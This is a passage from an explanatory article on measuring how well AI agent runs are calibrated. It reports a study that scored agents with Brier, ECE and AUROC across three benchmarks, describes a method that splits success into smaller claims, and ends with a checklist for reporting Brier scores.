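King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, had a second model read each finished agent run and estimate its chance of success. The second model could not run code or repeat any step. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model MiniMax-M3, and worked on harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, office workflows in EnterpriseOps-Gym, and long tasks in SkillsBench that call for specialized skills.

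The table gives Brier scores averaged over the three agents. The last column is the score for reporting the overall success rate every time.

| Benchmark | Runs | Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | Qwen-3.8 27B, asked directly | Qwen-3.8 27B, split into claims | Constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 900 | 73.3% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 975 | 39.2% | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
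| SkillsBench | 219 | 48.9% | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the study, did worst on office work. Its ECE there was 0.58, which implies an average confidence of about 0.97 in runs that succeeded 39% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. Its Brier score on software looks respectable mainly because most of the repairs worked. Its AUROC there was only 0.57.

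The better results come from a method that breaks "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "no new bug appeared". For each claim, a model gathers evidence from the run and gives a confidence, and the method multiplies the confidences. Multiplying lowers the overall confidence, which helps when the model is overconfident. With the smaller Qwen model, the method halved the Brier score on office work and cost only 4 to 7 cents per run.

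King and colleagues show that the gain is mostly in calibration. On repairs by Claude Opus 4.7, the method lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.19 to 0.11, but its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54. Even the best scores in the table only match or barely beat the constant report. However, the method works without past results, while a constant report requires knowing the success rate in advance.

Another estimate in the study used the probability a separate model assigned to the agent's last action. It had an ECE of 0.10 on software and an AUROC of 0.47. Its values clustered near the success rate, so it looked well calibrated without identifying any failures.

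Agents from these two studies shouldn't be ranked together because the studies used different problems and different agent programs, and the confidence estimates came from the agent itself in one study and from a reader in the other. All the agents in these comparisons came out by about mid-2026.

### A reporting checklist

A published Brier score needs enough detail for readers to recalculate it and compare it with another agent's. The example below uses agent C from the earlier decomposition. The agent reported a confidence of 1.0 on 50 tasks and 0.5 on another 50. Brackets show 95% intervals.

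| Item | Example entry for agent C |
|---|---|
| What the confidence refers to | Probability that the patch passes the hidden tests, asked after the work ends |
| Number of tasks and runs | 100 tasks, one run each |
| Accuracy | 60% (50–70%) |
| Brier score and its scale | 0.175 on the 0-to-1 scale (0.13–0.22) |
| Calibration term, resolution and uncertainty term | 0.025, 0.090 and 0.240, grouped by exact confidence |
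| Skill score | 0.27 (about 0.12–0.43) |
| Combined reward and λ | 0.425 with λ = 1 (0.30–0.55) |
| Missing reports | None; the rule was to fill in 0.5 |
| Runs that hit a limit | None; the rule was to count them as failures |
| Grading errors | Share of right patches rejected and of wrong patches accepted, from a hand-checked sample |

The grader should also publish one row per run with the task name, the stated confidence and the verdict. Readers can then choose another λ, try other bins, or compare two agents on the tasks they share.
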